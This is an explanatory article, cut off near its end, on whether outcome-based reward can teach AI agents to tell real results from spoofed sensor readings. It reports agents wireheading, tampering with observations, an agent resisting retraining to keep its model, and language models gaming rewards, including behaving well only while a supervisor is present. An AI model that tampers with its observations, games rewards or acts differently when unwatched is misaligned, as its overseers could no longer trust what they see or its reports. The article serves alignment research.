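# Training agents to distinguish true outcomes from spoofed observations

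## What separates a true outcome from a spoofed observation?

An artificial agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that takes in information through sensors and chooses actions. Its designers usually want some result in the world, such as a clean floor or food on a table, and that result is the true outcome. The agent receives observations, such as camera images, readings, logs or replies from software tools. A spoofed observation shows an outcome that did not happen, because something interfered with the process that produces observations. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and one of its open problems is whether training can make an agent tell the difference and pursue the true outcome.

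Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, gives a simple example in *Environmental goals*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent watches the room through a video camera. A person also watches, and presses a button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. Each press sends the agent a reward. As long as presses and apricots coincide, learning to cause a press is the same as learning to serve apricots.

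The entry lists four ways for the reward to arrive without the apricot:

- The agent makes a cheap fake apricot that fools the observer.
- The agent gains control of the physical button.
- The agent changes the relation between the button and the signal it receives, so that an unpressed button registers as a press.
- The agent takes over the reward channel and feeds in whatever it likes.

Only the fake apricot requires the observer to make a mistake. In the other cases, the agent would get the reward even if she were perfectly vigilant. The designers had assumed that only one route led to the reward, but a sufficiently capable agent has others. They wanted what Yudkowsky calls an environmental goal, which is defined over states of the world rather than sensor readings.

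### States, observations and beliefs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through reward, a number that scores what happens as it acts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the basic loop, in which the agent acts, receives an observation from the environment, updates its internal state, and acts again. The policy is the rule that picks the action, and training adjusts it to raise the expected sum of rewards.

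For an agent that cannot see everything, the usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it into artificial intelligence from operations research. It has six parts:

- S, the possible states of the world (apricot on the plate or not, photograph hanging in front of the lens or not);
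- A, the actions open to the agent;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The agent receives only o and has to infer s from it, which is hard because different states can look alike. Kaelbling and her co-authors describe a robot in an office building to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Murphy's example is an image of a door, which could match many places in a building. He calls this perceptual aliasing. A policy that used only the latest image would do the same thing in front of every such door.

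The remedy is memory, in the form of a belief: a probability b(s) for each state, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum predicts where the action has probably led. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four squares in a row. The third is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would run into a wall stays put. The agent starts with probability one third on each of the three identical squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 for squares 1,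 2 and 4. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of square 4 is 0.736, so the agent has a fairly good idea of where it is even though both observations were the same.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.2 to a real apricot on the plate, 0.1 to a photograph of an apricot in front of the lens, and 0.7 to a bare plate. The camera then shows an apricot. This rules out the bare plate and raises the other two probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3. Their ratio is still two to one because the image was equally likely under both. To learn more, the agent has to act, for example by moving the camera to one side, which would reveal the edge of a photograph nine times in ten. If no edge appears, the probability of a real apricot rises to about 0.95.

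If the agent had initially given no probability to photographs, the first image would have convinced it completely. Its belief is therefore only as good as its observation model, the learned account of how images arise, and that model has to include interference.

The POMDP formalism assumes the agent has the correct observation model, O. A trained agent has to learn it from experience. Even with the correct O, Murphy describes computing the belief and the best policy exactly as "wildly intractable", so real systems approximate. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained neural network contains anything like an observation model, since the formalism does not settle this.

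### Reward for states and reward for observations

In the POMDP, the reward depends on the true state, regardless of what the camera shows. Ignoring the action, we can write an outcome reward as R(s) = 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if there is not. An appearance reward is R(o) = 1 if the image shows an apricot. A reward from a judge who sees only observations is also an appearance reward. This includes the reward from the woman with the button, even though she means to reward apricots.

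Suppose state s₁ has an apricot on the plate, state s₂ has a bare plate and a photograph of an apricot, and both produce the same image o\*. Then R(s₁) = 1 and R(s₂) = 0, but an agent rewarded for its observation receives R(o\*) in both states. No choice of R(o) can change this, because a function returns only one value for each input. Noisy sensors don't help either if each observation is equally likely in both states, because the expected value of R(o) is then the same in both.

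The agent then pursues whichever state is easier to reach. Suppose fetching an apricot succeeds 80% of the time and holding up a photograph succeeds 99% of the time. Under R(o), the two plans are worth 0.8 and 0.99, so the agent chooses the photograph. Under R(s), fetching the apricot is still worth 0.8, but holding up the photograph is worth 0.

Theory papers can stipulate the outcome reward. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025), for example, perturbs the agent's observations but defines the reward as a function of the true state and the action, plus a noise term for things like measurement error. But anyone training a real agent has to compute that reward from available data.

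*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) remarks that the literature does not sufficiently highlight an assumption about rewards. In learning settings, the agent's actions may depend on past rewards, so researchers implicitly treat the reward as part of what the agent observes. In the apricot example, an outcome reward that keeps arriving while the agent works is in effect a second sensor that reports on apricots, so the agent can succeed without understanding its camera. The harder and more useful case is one where training computes the reward from privileged information, meaning facts about the true state that the agent does not receive when it acts, and the agent must rely on the camera alone.

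### Accident, tampering and adversaries

Some misleading observations are accidents, such as the corridor that looks like a corner. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a worse example, in which a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. Unlike ordinary noise, which averages out, this fault raises the reading every time the robot stands there. The first time is an accident, but an agent that learns from the sensor's reading will go back, so the later false readings are no longer accidental.

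Once the agent goes back to get the reading, it is tampering, which means spoofing its own sensors or the measurements that decide its reward. In the extreme form, wireheading, the agent hijacks its reward channel and sets the reward to the maximum. The belief formula includes the agent's own action a, so an agent that has just hung a photograph in front of its lens has strong evidence, which other observers may lack, that the apricot in the image is not real.

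The system loses this advantage when an adversary does the spoofing, because it has no action of its own to remember and the adversary changes the spoof in response to the defence. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an army that trains a system to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviets hear about it and start disguising their tanks. Spammers already disguise their messages in a similar way to get past spam filters.

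These differences affect what training can achieve. An agent could learn not to tamper with its reward button and still be helpless when someone else tampers with it. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that if an outsider interfered with the button, he would be more hopeful about an agent that had learned to aim at the cause of its sense data than about one that had only learned not to tamper. He states this as an expectation, without experimental evidence.

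### Knowing and preferring

Words like "knows" and "wants" can mislead when applied to an agent, so minimal definitions help. Taylor and colleagues say that a system has beliefs about a domain if it can make predictions about that domain, and has goals if it is optimising some objective function. By these definitions, an agent knows that an observation is fake when it assigns high probability to states where the outcome did not happen. It prefers the real outcome when it chooses actions for their effect on R(s).

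An agent can know that its observed reward may differ from the true reward and still maximize the observed one. Everitt and colleagues make this precise by defining two agents. They write Ṙ(s) for the true reward in a state and R̂(s) for the reward the agent observes there, which a fault or a hijack may have corrupted. Each possible world fixes both rewards in every state, and both agents have the same belief about which world they are in. One agent picks the policy with the highest expected true reward, and the other picks the policy with the highest expected observed reward.

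Suppose both agents are in the house with the shower, and cleaning is worth 0.6 on either measure. Both are 95% sure that the shower's reading of 1 is a short circuit and that the true reward there is 0. The agent that maximises true reward expects only 0.05 from the shower, so it cleans. The agent that maximises observed reward expects 1 from the shower whether or not the sensor is broken, so it goes there, and it would do the same if it were 100% sure of the short circuit. Neither agent misperceives the world, because in this model they see its state directly and only the reward signal is corrupt.

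Correctly labeling spoofed images in a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent would refrain from producing them. Better knowledge may even make the problem worse, because an agent that pursues appearances can use an accurate observation model to build better fakes. An agent that prefers true outcomes can still fail through ignorance. If it wants real apricots but doesn't know about wax ones, it will stop work as soon as a prankster puts a wax apricot on the plate.

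### The problem as MIRI posed it

The 2016 agenda includes this problem among its eight research topics, under the name "generalizable environmental goals". The topic is how to build systems that robustly pursue goals about the state of the environment rather than about their own sensory data. In the agenda's example, trainers want a system to put food, such as a sandwich, in a room. They might put various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good, or station a person in the room with a button to press whenever food is present. But if the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are, the training data fit "put food in the room" and "produce this object" equally well.

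One response is to add sensors and make them harder to deceive. Taylor and colleagues doubt that this will scale to highly capable systems. They consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never thinking of a particular strategy. They want a system that would not give a high rating to a plan to "fool all sensors at once" even if it found one.

They then compare three states. In state A there is a sandwich in the room. In state B there is a printed picture in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale, and a person whom the system has tricked into pressing the button. The two give the same observations now but not later, since moving the camera would expose the print in B. A system that represents states by the future observations they predict could therefore tell A from B, and could plausibly learn to value them differently. In state C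 the system has unplugged its camera and scale and connected itself to a virtual world of its own making, programmed to return whatever observations would have followed from A. Predicting future observations no longer separates the two. The agenda suggests looking at the history that led up to each state as well, and says that the idea still needs formal and empirical work. (Yudkowsky's Arbital entry also sketches a formal toy problem, in which the agent's range of action widens after an initial training phase.)

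Another possible answer is to change what training rewards. Developers could put the agent in settings where spoofs occur, compute its reward from the true outcome, and give it only ordinary observations to act on. An agent that mistakes a photograph of an apricot for a real one would then lose reward, so training should favour policies that track how images are produced and how that process can go wrong. The hypothesis is that this agent would learn an observation model and so resist spoofing, by itself or by others. But the agent might learn an excellent model of its camera and still prefer whatever signal indicated apricots during training to the apricots themselves.

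## What do agents do when they are rewarded for appearances?

An agent whose reward depends on what it observes may be able to get reward by changing its observations instead of the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out which kinds of agent would do this. In its thought experiment, a "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the world produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ), where d is a program that the agent supplies as part of its action. At first d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent could replace it with a program that always outputs the same observation, whatever the world produces.

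Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but the idealisation is useful because poor planning can't explain the agent's failures. They compare four versions, which differ only in what counts as utility and how much the future matters.

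The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to output the maximum reward, 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes the agent would get the full reward in a world without the box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9. A higher r̄ means the agent must be more confident that the box exists, but for any r̄ below 1, it will use the box once it is confident enough.

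The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to hijack, because its designers wrote the goal into its utility function. But they defined the goal over observations, so faked observations can satisfy it. The agent also prefers to reach the goal early, because each step of delay halves the goal's value. Suppose faking success with the box takes two steps and achieving it takes ten. The agent will then use the box if it thinks the probability that the box works is above 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%.

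The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It sets the box to produce something monotonous.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would expect. Its utility rises as its history rules out possible environments, and it can learn nothing about the world behind the box from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to act similarly. But an agent that seeks information about everything has no particular reason to do a specific task, such as serving apricots.

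The reinforcement-learning agent also needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can leave the rest of the observation intact and still know that the plate is bare. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the actual state of the world.

An agent with a delusion box might still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code, so something outside the box could end the stream of reward. In a simplified case, they argue, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, and assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists.

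### Can a better reward for images fix this?

Grading images more carefully doesn't help when two states produce the same image, since both must get the same score. For example, if an image is black, the lights may be off or the agent may have covered the lens, and even a careful judge couldn't tell which from the image alone.

Whether an image-based reward leads to good behaviour depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose the designers want a robot to gather the blue blocks in a room, and reward it for the amount of blue in its camera image. This may work well while the robot can only push blocks. If someone leaves a brush and a tin of blue paint in the room, the same reward favours painting the wall. The designers can't tell from the reward function alone that the reward is safe. They would have to know every way to make the image blue, including ways that a more capable robot would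 discover later.

Fully observable worlds are an exception. If every state looks different to the agent, the number of states is finite and each action has a predictable result, then a theorem guarantees that there is a reward on the current observation for which all optimal behaviour is desirable. The designers still have to find that reward, and a robot with a camera does not meet these conditions. The problem is also easier if the reward can depend on a long history of observations and not just the latest one. The whole argument is about the best policy for a given reward, and training may produce a different policy.

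### Pictures taped to the lens

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies a small grid world in which the agent can do this kind of tampering. The agent moves around and pushes rocks and diamonds, and the designers want diamonds in a goal area. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in its most recent observation of the goal area.

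Two special tiles let the agent alter its own view, which covers four tiles. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to a tile in view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to the camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear. The grid has one real diamond, but the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

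A camera with a photograph in front of it still correctly shows what is in front of it, so Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the relation between the image and the features that matter for the task, such as the positions of diamonds. They write O = O(S; Θ), where S includes those features and Θ determines how they map to the observation. Some changes in Θ are harmless, such as when the agent turns its head, but pushing Θ outside the range that the designers intended is tampering.

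They analyse the incentives with causal influence diagrams, which draw the agent's decisions, the facts about the world and the reward as nodes, with arrows for influence and information. The agent can have an instrumental goal to change something, meaning that the change is a means to reward, only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward. In this world such a path exists:

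action → Θ → observation → reward

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent may therefore have an incentive to tamper. A path in the diagram shows only that the incentive is possible, because the effects its arrows represent might cancel out. If there is no path, the incentive is ruled out.

The diagram also contains a weaker incentive not to tamper with the camera. The agent needs its camera to choose its later actions, so covering the lens with fake diamonds would make those choices worse. This incentive disappears if the reward comes from a separate camera that the agent doesn't need. If the agent can reach that camera, it can fake the image without losing any of its own sight, so a separate camera may not be safer.

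### Paying the agent for what it believes

One of the two remedies Everitt and colleagues discuss is to let the reward depend on the entire history of actions and observations. In the diamond world, the designers could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops, which is the efficient way to deliver the real diamond. Such a reward exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But designers who can write down that policy could program it directly, so the argument shows that a suitable reward is possible but is not much use as a method.

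The more interesting remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the state, so that observations matter only as evidence. An agent that remembers taping a diamond to its lens should not become more confident that a diamond is in the goal area, so it earns no reward for doing so.

In the earlier apricot example, whether the agent gains by checking depends on how the reward is defined. After one image, the agent gave probability 2/3 to a real apricot, and it could move the camera to look for the edge of a photograph. If the reward is that probability, moving the camera does not raise the expected reward. With probability 0.7 no edge appears and the belief rises to about 0.95, and with probability 0.3 an edge appears and the belief falls to zero, so the average is still 2/3. Now suppose that the designers give a reward of 1 only when the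 belief is above 0.9. The agent then has a 70% chance of getting the reward if it looks, and no chance otherwise. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that a reward function can be designed to give reward only once it is clear that the task is done, which gives the agent a reason to produce the evidence.

The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can seek out belief states that the reward function misinterprets. Correct interpretation is hard when the belief is the internal state of a neural network. The observations must also reveal progress on the task at least sometimes, because a model that learns only to predict future observations need not track diamonds that will never affect those observations. The diamond world meets the second condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can always restore it.

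Learning creates a further problem because it can change how the agent's model encodes its beliefs. One version of the model might encode 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would then reward the opposite outcome, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its current model, and so resist further training. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use. In their diagram, no path leads from the agent's actions through the future model to reward, so the agent has no incentive to interfere with the model. This assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

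Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that his approach needs an accurate model of the environment, but argues that an agent without one has simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while drying its hair. This is a fair defence against the charge that the agent will hijack its own reward. The defence is weaker when someone else does the spoofing, because an agent rewarded according to its beliefs still receives full reward when it is fooled.

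Under Hibbard's scheme, later observations are the only outside check on the agent's belief. With outcome reward, a trainer who knows the true outcome can withhold reward from an agent that is confidently wrong. Everitt and colleagues did not run experiments on any of these designs, but they suggest starting with REALab, a platform for testing tampering.

### A bucket over the head

Trained agents do take the shortcut in a simple test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid environments for safety problems. In one, the agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their tiles. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent's reward at each step depends on how many tomatoes look watered.

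One cell contains a bucket. When the agent steps there, it puts the bucket over its head, and every tomato looks watered, though the plants don't change. Leike and colleagues also keep a performance score, hidden from the agent, that counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

The researchers trained agents with A2C and Rainbow, two deep reinforcement-learning methods that were recent at the time. Each agent used a small neural network and trained for a million steps, with 20 random seeds. The researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. Both agents learned to get high visible reward by using the bucket instead of watering the plants, and did poorly on the hidden score.

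Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test may be unfair, because the agent may not be able to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters everything at once. While the agent stands in the bucket cell, the two look identical and give the same reward.

The bucket and a sprinkler look different once the agent steps away, because a sprinkler would leave the tomatoes wet. An agent with some memory could learn this from experience. The networks in this test had almost no memory, so they were poorly equipped to learn it. The reward also gave them no incentive to, because even an agent that fully understood the bucket would have earned the most by standing in it.

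Leike and colleagues separate specification problems from robustness problems. Lava blocking the path to a goal is a robustness problem because an agent loses reward by falling in, so training pushes it to improve. More training and skill give no such push in a specification problem, where the reward function rewards the wrong behavior. They think this makes specification problems more urgent.

A designer who knew about the bucket could easily make an agent water tomatoes in this particular grid, either by giving no reward whenever the agent stands on the bucket's cell or by training on the hidden score directly. Leike and colleagues say that an agent trained by peeking at that score would not count as progress, because they want solutions that carry over to other problems. Outcome reward is a way of peeking during training, so it is of much use only if it teaches the agent something that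 still helps when the bucket is a different object and nobody is supplying the hidden score.

### Language models among the tomatoes

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025. The prompts contained the grid, the symbol for the agent, the four possible moves and the last few steps. They did not mention a goal, a reward or the meaning of any other symbol, because the researchers did not want the models to recognise the tests. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. These were the average tomato scores that Çağatan and Zhao report:

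| Model | Tomatoes really watered (hidden score) | Tomatoes that looked watered (observed score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 15 | 55 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the large gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The models did spend time in the bucket, since nothing else separates the two scores, but it is less clear that they were exploiting anything. Nobody had told them to water tomatoes or that visible tomatoes earned points, and even the highest observed score was under a quarter of the maximum. A model that happened to step onto an unexplained symbol and then saw a garden full of healthy plants might well have stayed there. Qwen3-235B-Instruct apparently never used the bucket, as its two scores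 match for every random seed, but it also did poorly at watering tomatoes.

In another of Çağatan and Zhao's results, Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved an excellent hidden score of 41.27 on a task about accepting shutdown. When they read its reasoning, they found that the model had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and had walked straight into it. Since a misunderstanding can produce a good score, it can also produce a bad one.

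They also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. These runs are better evidence of what reward does, although they did not include the tomato task. In one task, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to sail laps around a track and earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn points by stepping back and forth over a single arrow, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to do this. Their observed score settled at about 22 and their hidden score ended near 0, while completing laps would have earned about 50. The observations in Boat Race are all accurate, so this is an example of a badly chosen reward rather than a spoofed observation.

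The task called Absent Supervisor is closer to the problem of appearances. The agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a short one across a forbidden tile. Crossing the tile costs 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score always subtracts the 30 points. After training, the largest model had an observed score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. A gap of 15 is what an agent would get by crossing the tile in every unsupervised episode. And since 40 is roughly the maximum, the model can't have been taking many punishments. It had apparently learned to stay off the tile when the supervisor was there and to cross it when she wasn't. (Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs on these two tasks before they had fully converged, to save money.)

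Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, because the models are competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut immediately and settle on it before they discover the safe policy. They tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them 10 past steps instead of 2, and rewarding randomness in their outputs. The models still converged on the same shortcuts. Poor exploration fits the results in Boat Race, where the models never sampled a policy that completed laps, but it can't fully explain those in Absent Supervisor. Without a supervisor, the long path earns less than the short one, so an agent that explored both thoroughly would have even more reason to choose the forbidden tile.

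In Absent Supervisor, training greatly improved the 14-billion-parameter model's true performance, even as a gap opened between its observed and true scores. Both scores were −62.5 before training. An appearance reward can look like a success because most of what the model learns at first is useful. Someone who sees only the observed score cannot tell when the model stops learning useful behavior.

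### Judges who see part of the scene

People who judge an agent by eye can reward it for appearances, just as a reward function that counts visible tomatoes can. OpenAI described an example in a 2017 post about learning from human preferences. In this method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict which clips they prefer, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth.

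Some of the hand's early movements happened to look like grasping, people preferred those clips, and training made the movements more common. This process can produce a convincing fake without any intent to deceive. The hand did not interfere with the camera, and the policy controlling it did not need to represent the camera or the judges. The white lines fixed the problem for one camera angle, and they were added because someone had noticed it.

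A learned reward function can add errors of its own. Leike and colleagues expect an agent to exploit slight errors in the function in situations where it has received little human feedback. They also warn that an agent might still modify its observations after plenty of feedback, since the people giving the feedback may be looking at the modified observations.

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what training does when human judges see only part of what happened. They model a judge who forms a belief about the unseen part and rates the agent accordingly. Her rating can then be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error is the average amount by which she rates behaviour too highly, counting zero wherever she doesn't. The underestimation error is the average amount by which she rates it too low. It follows that

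average rating − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

They define two failures by comparing the agent's policy with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the agent gets a better rating and the judge's overestimation error is higher. In overjustification, the judge's underestimation error is lower, but so is the true value, because the agent gives up some of the real outcome to make a better impression.

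Suppose an agent installs software and a person reads only its log. The agent could hide the error messages so that a failed installation looks successful, which is called deceptive inflation. Or it could install the software properly but waste time writing a long, accurate log to reassure the person, who tends to distrust short ones, which is called overjustification.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such ratings goes wrong, at least one of these failures must occur. Suppose the best policy has a true value of 8 and the judge rates it 7, while training produces a policy with a true value of 6 and a rating of 9. The rating minus the true value has risen from −1 to +3, so by the equation above, the overestimation error has risen, the underestimation error has fallen, or both. A rise in overestimation error is deceptive inflation here because the rating has risen too, and a fall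 in underestimation error is overjustification because the true value has fallen too. The proof assumes only that the judge has a partial view and that training finds the policy she rates highest, so it holds regardless of what the agent knows or intends.

If the designers know what the judge could see and how she interprets it, they can sometimes work backwards from her ratings to what she wanted. Lang and colleagues give examples in which this removes both failures. In other cases, several objectives would lead her to give the same ratings, so collecting more ratings would not reveal which objective is hers.

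## Why would reward for real outcomes teach an agent to model its sensors?

The main reason to expect outcome reward to teach an agent about its camera is that every successful spoof costs it reward.

In a POMDP, let Q(h, a) be the highest future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a after history h, which is everything it has observed and done. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) explains the standard result that Q depends on the history only through the belief. The best action therefore depends only on the belief, so an agent that keeps track of its belief can forget the rest of its history and still act optimally.

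A correct belief in turn requires an observation model that includes interference. An agent whose model leaves out photographs will sometimes stop while the plate is bare, and those episodes get no outcome reward. Training strengthens behaviour that gets more reward, so it should favour policies that act as if they accounted for photographs.

Reward for real outcomes teaches an agent to model its sensors only if spoofs occur in training, they reduce the agent's reward enough to matter, and the agent has a better option than trusting the image.

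### A picture over the lens

Suppose a robot has to make sure that an item is on a table. The item is already there with probability 0.5. A camera with an uncovered lens shows "present" with probability 0.95 if the item is there and 0.05 if it is not. A picture covers the lens with probability q, and the camera then shows "present" whatever is on the table. The robot can't see whether the lens is covered.

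When the robot stops, it gets a reward of 1 if the item is on the table and 0 if not. It can touch the table before stopping, which lowers its reward by 0.1. If it finds nothing there, it fetches the item, so touching always leads to a reward of 0.9.

The camera shows "present" with probability 0.95(1 − q) + q if the item is there, and 0.05(1 − q) + q if it is not. Since the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the belief after seeing "present" is

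b = (0.95 + 0.05q) / (1 + q).

This is 0.95 when q = 0 and 0.80 when q = 0.2. Stopping is worth b and touching is worth 0.9, so touching pays when

(0.95 + 0.05q) / (1 + q) < 0.9,

which simplifies to 0.05 < 0.85q, or q > 0.059.

The robot should always touch after "absent". The picture never shows "absent", so that reading can't be spoofed, and the item is there with probability only 0.05. The two sensible policies are therefore to trust the camera and touch only after "absent", or to touch every time.

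| Probability of a covered lens, q | Belief after "present" | Average reward, trusting the camera | Average reward, always touching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.925 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.941 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| 0.059 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.713 | 0.900 |

Touching is valuable because the robot can act on what it finds. If the camera isn't spoofed, touching after "present" prevents a mistake in 5% of cases. Each mistake loses 1 unit of reward, so touching saves 0.05 on average, less than the 0.1 penalty for doing it. When q is 0.2, touching prevents a mistake in 20% of cases and saves 0.2 on average, which is more than the penalty.

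Now suppose the robot earns 1 whenever the final image shows "present". After it sees "present", stopping earns 1 and touching earns at most 0.9, so stopping is better for every value of q. After it sees "absent", it could fetch the item, but a new image from the uncovered camera would still miss it 5% of the time, so fetching is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. Covering the lens with a picture is worth 1 minus a penalty for effort. If that penalty is also 0.1, covering is worth 0.9, so the robot covers the lens. Under outcome reward, covering the lens and stopping would be worth 0.05 before subtracting the effort penalty.

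The robot with appearance reward also benefits from other people's spoofs, because it doesn't need to hang a picture when one is already there. Its average reward is 0.95 + 0.05q. But it never fetches anything, so the item is on the table in exactly half of the episodes, the same as without a robot.

### What training would and would not reward

Rare spoofs give the outcome-rewarded robot no reason to check. Below the threshold of 0.059, its best policy is the same as if nobody ever covered a lens. If one lens in a hundred is covered, training even discourages checking, because always touching earns 0.021 less than trusting the camera. Just above the threshold, training favours checking only weakly. At q = 0.07, always touching earns about 0.005 more per episode, and the robot would need to trust the camera for some 2,300 episodes before the sampling error in its average reward was that small.

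Designers can lower the threshold by reducing the reward the robot loses by touching. If it loses 0.05 or less, touching is worthwhile whenever there are any spoofs, but if it loses 0.2, touching is worthwhile only when q exceeds 0.2. Designers could also penalise the robot for stopping when the item is missing. With a penalty of 1, stopping is worth 2b − 1, which is 0.9 with an honest camera, so any chance of a covered lens makes touching the better choice. Or they could stage more spoofs in training than the robot will meet later, although it would then check more often than it needs to.

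More images from the same camera are a poor substitute for touch. Suppose the picture stays in place and an honest camera's errors are independent. With no spoofs, a second "present" would raise the belief from 0.95 to 0.997. At q = 0.2, it raises the belief only from 0.80 to 0.82. After twenty in a row the belief has fallen to 0.71, because an honest camera would probably have missed the item at least once by then. The robot needs a second source of evidence whose errors don't come from the same picture. (If a spoof fools every sensor the robot has, a better observation model can't help.)

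The robot also needs memory. The twentieth image looks just like the first, so only a robot that remembers the earlier images can become suspicious of it. The robot would also need memory to suspect an image because it saw someone approach the lens with a photograph a minute ago.

The example also shows how an agent can act optimally without modelling its camera. At q = 0.2, the best policy is to touch the table whatever the camera shows, which a robot could learn to do while ignoring its camera completely. Below the threshold, the best policy is to believe every image. At any fixed q, then, one of these two simple policies is optimal, and neither requires the robot to represent whether the lens is covered.

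A robot benefits from learning a real observation model only if training varies the situation. Suppose half the rooms have photographs and a 40% chance of a covered lens, while the other rooms have neither. The average q is still 0.2. A robot that trusts its camera only in the rooms without photographs earns 0.9125 per episode, compared with 0.9 for always touching. Switching from blind trust to always touching gains 0.06, but learning when to trust the camera gains only another 0.0125. The robot will probably learn the habit of always touching first, and a designer who sees it checking everything may mistake that habit for an understanding of spoofs.

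The agent needs to track how uncertain it is, as well as which state is most likely. The item is probably present at a belief of either 0.95 or 0.80, but the robot should stop at 0.95 and touch at 0.80. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of feeding a belief into a reinforcement-learning agent on eight tasks. Encodings from which the belief could be accurately reconstructed did not necessarily help the agent act well. Pretraining the encoder on a task-specific target could also hurt performance when it discarded uncertainty that the agent needed for gathering information.

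### Does good performance require a belief?

The result about Q shows that a belief is enough for optimal action, but not that a successful agent must have one. Nayebi (2026) tries to show this stronger claim in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. He considers an agent that bets on what it would observe if it took certain actions, and measures the agent's regret, the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible.

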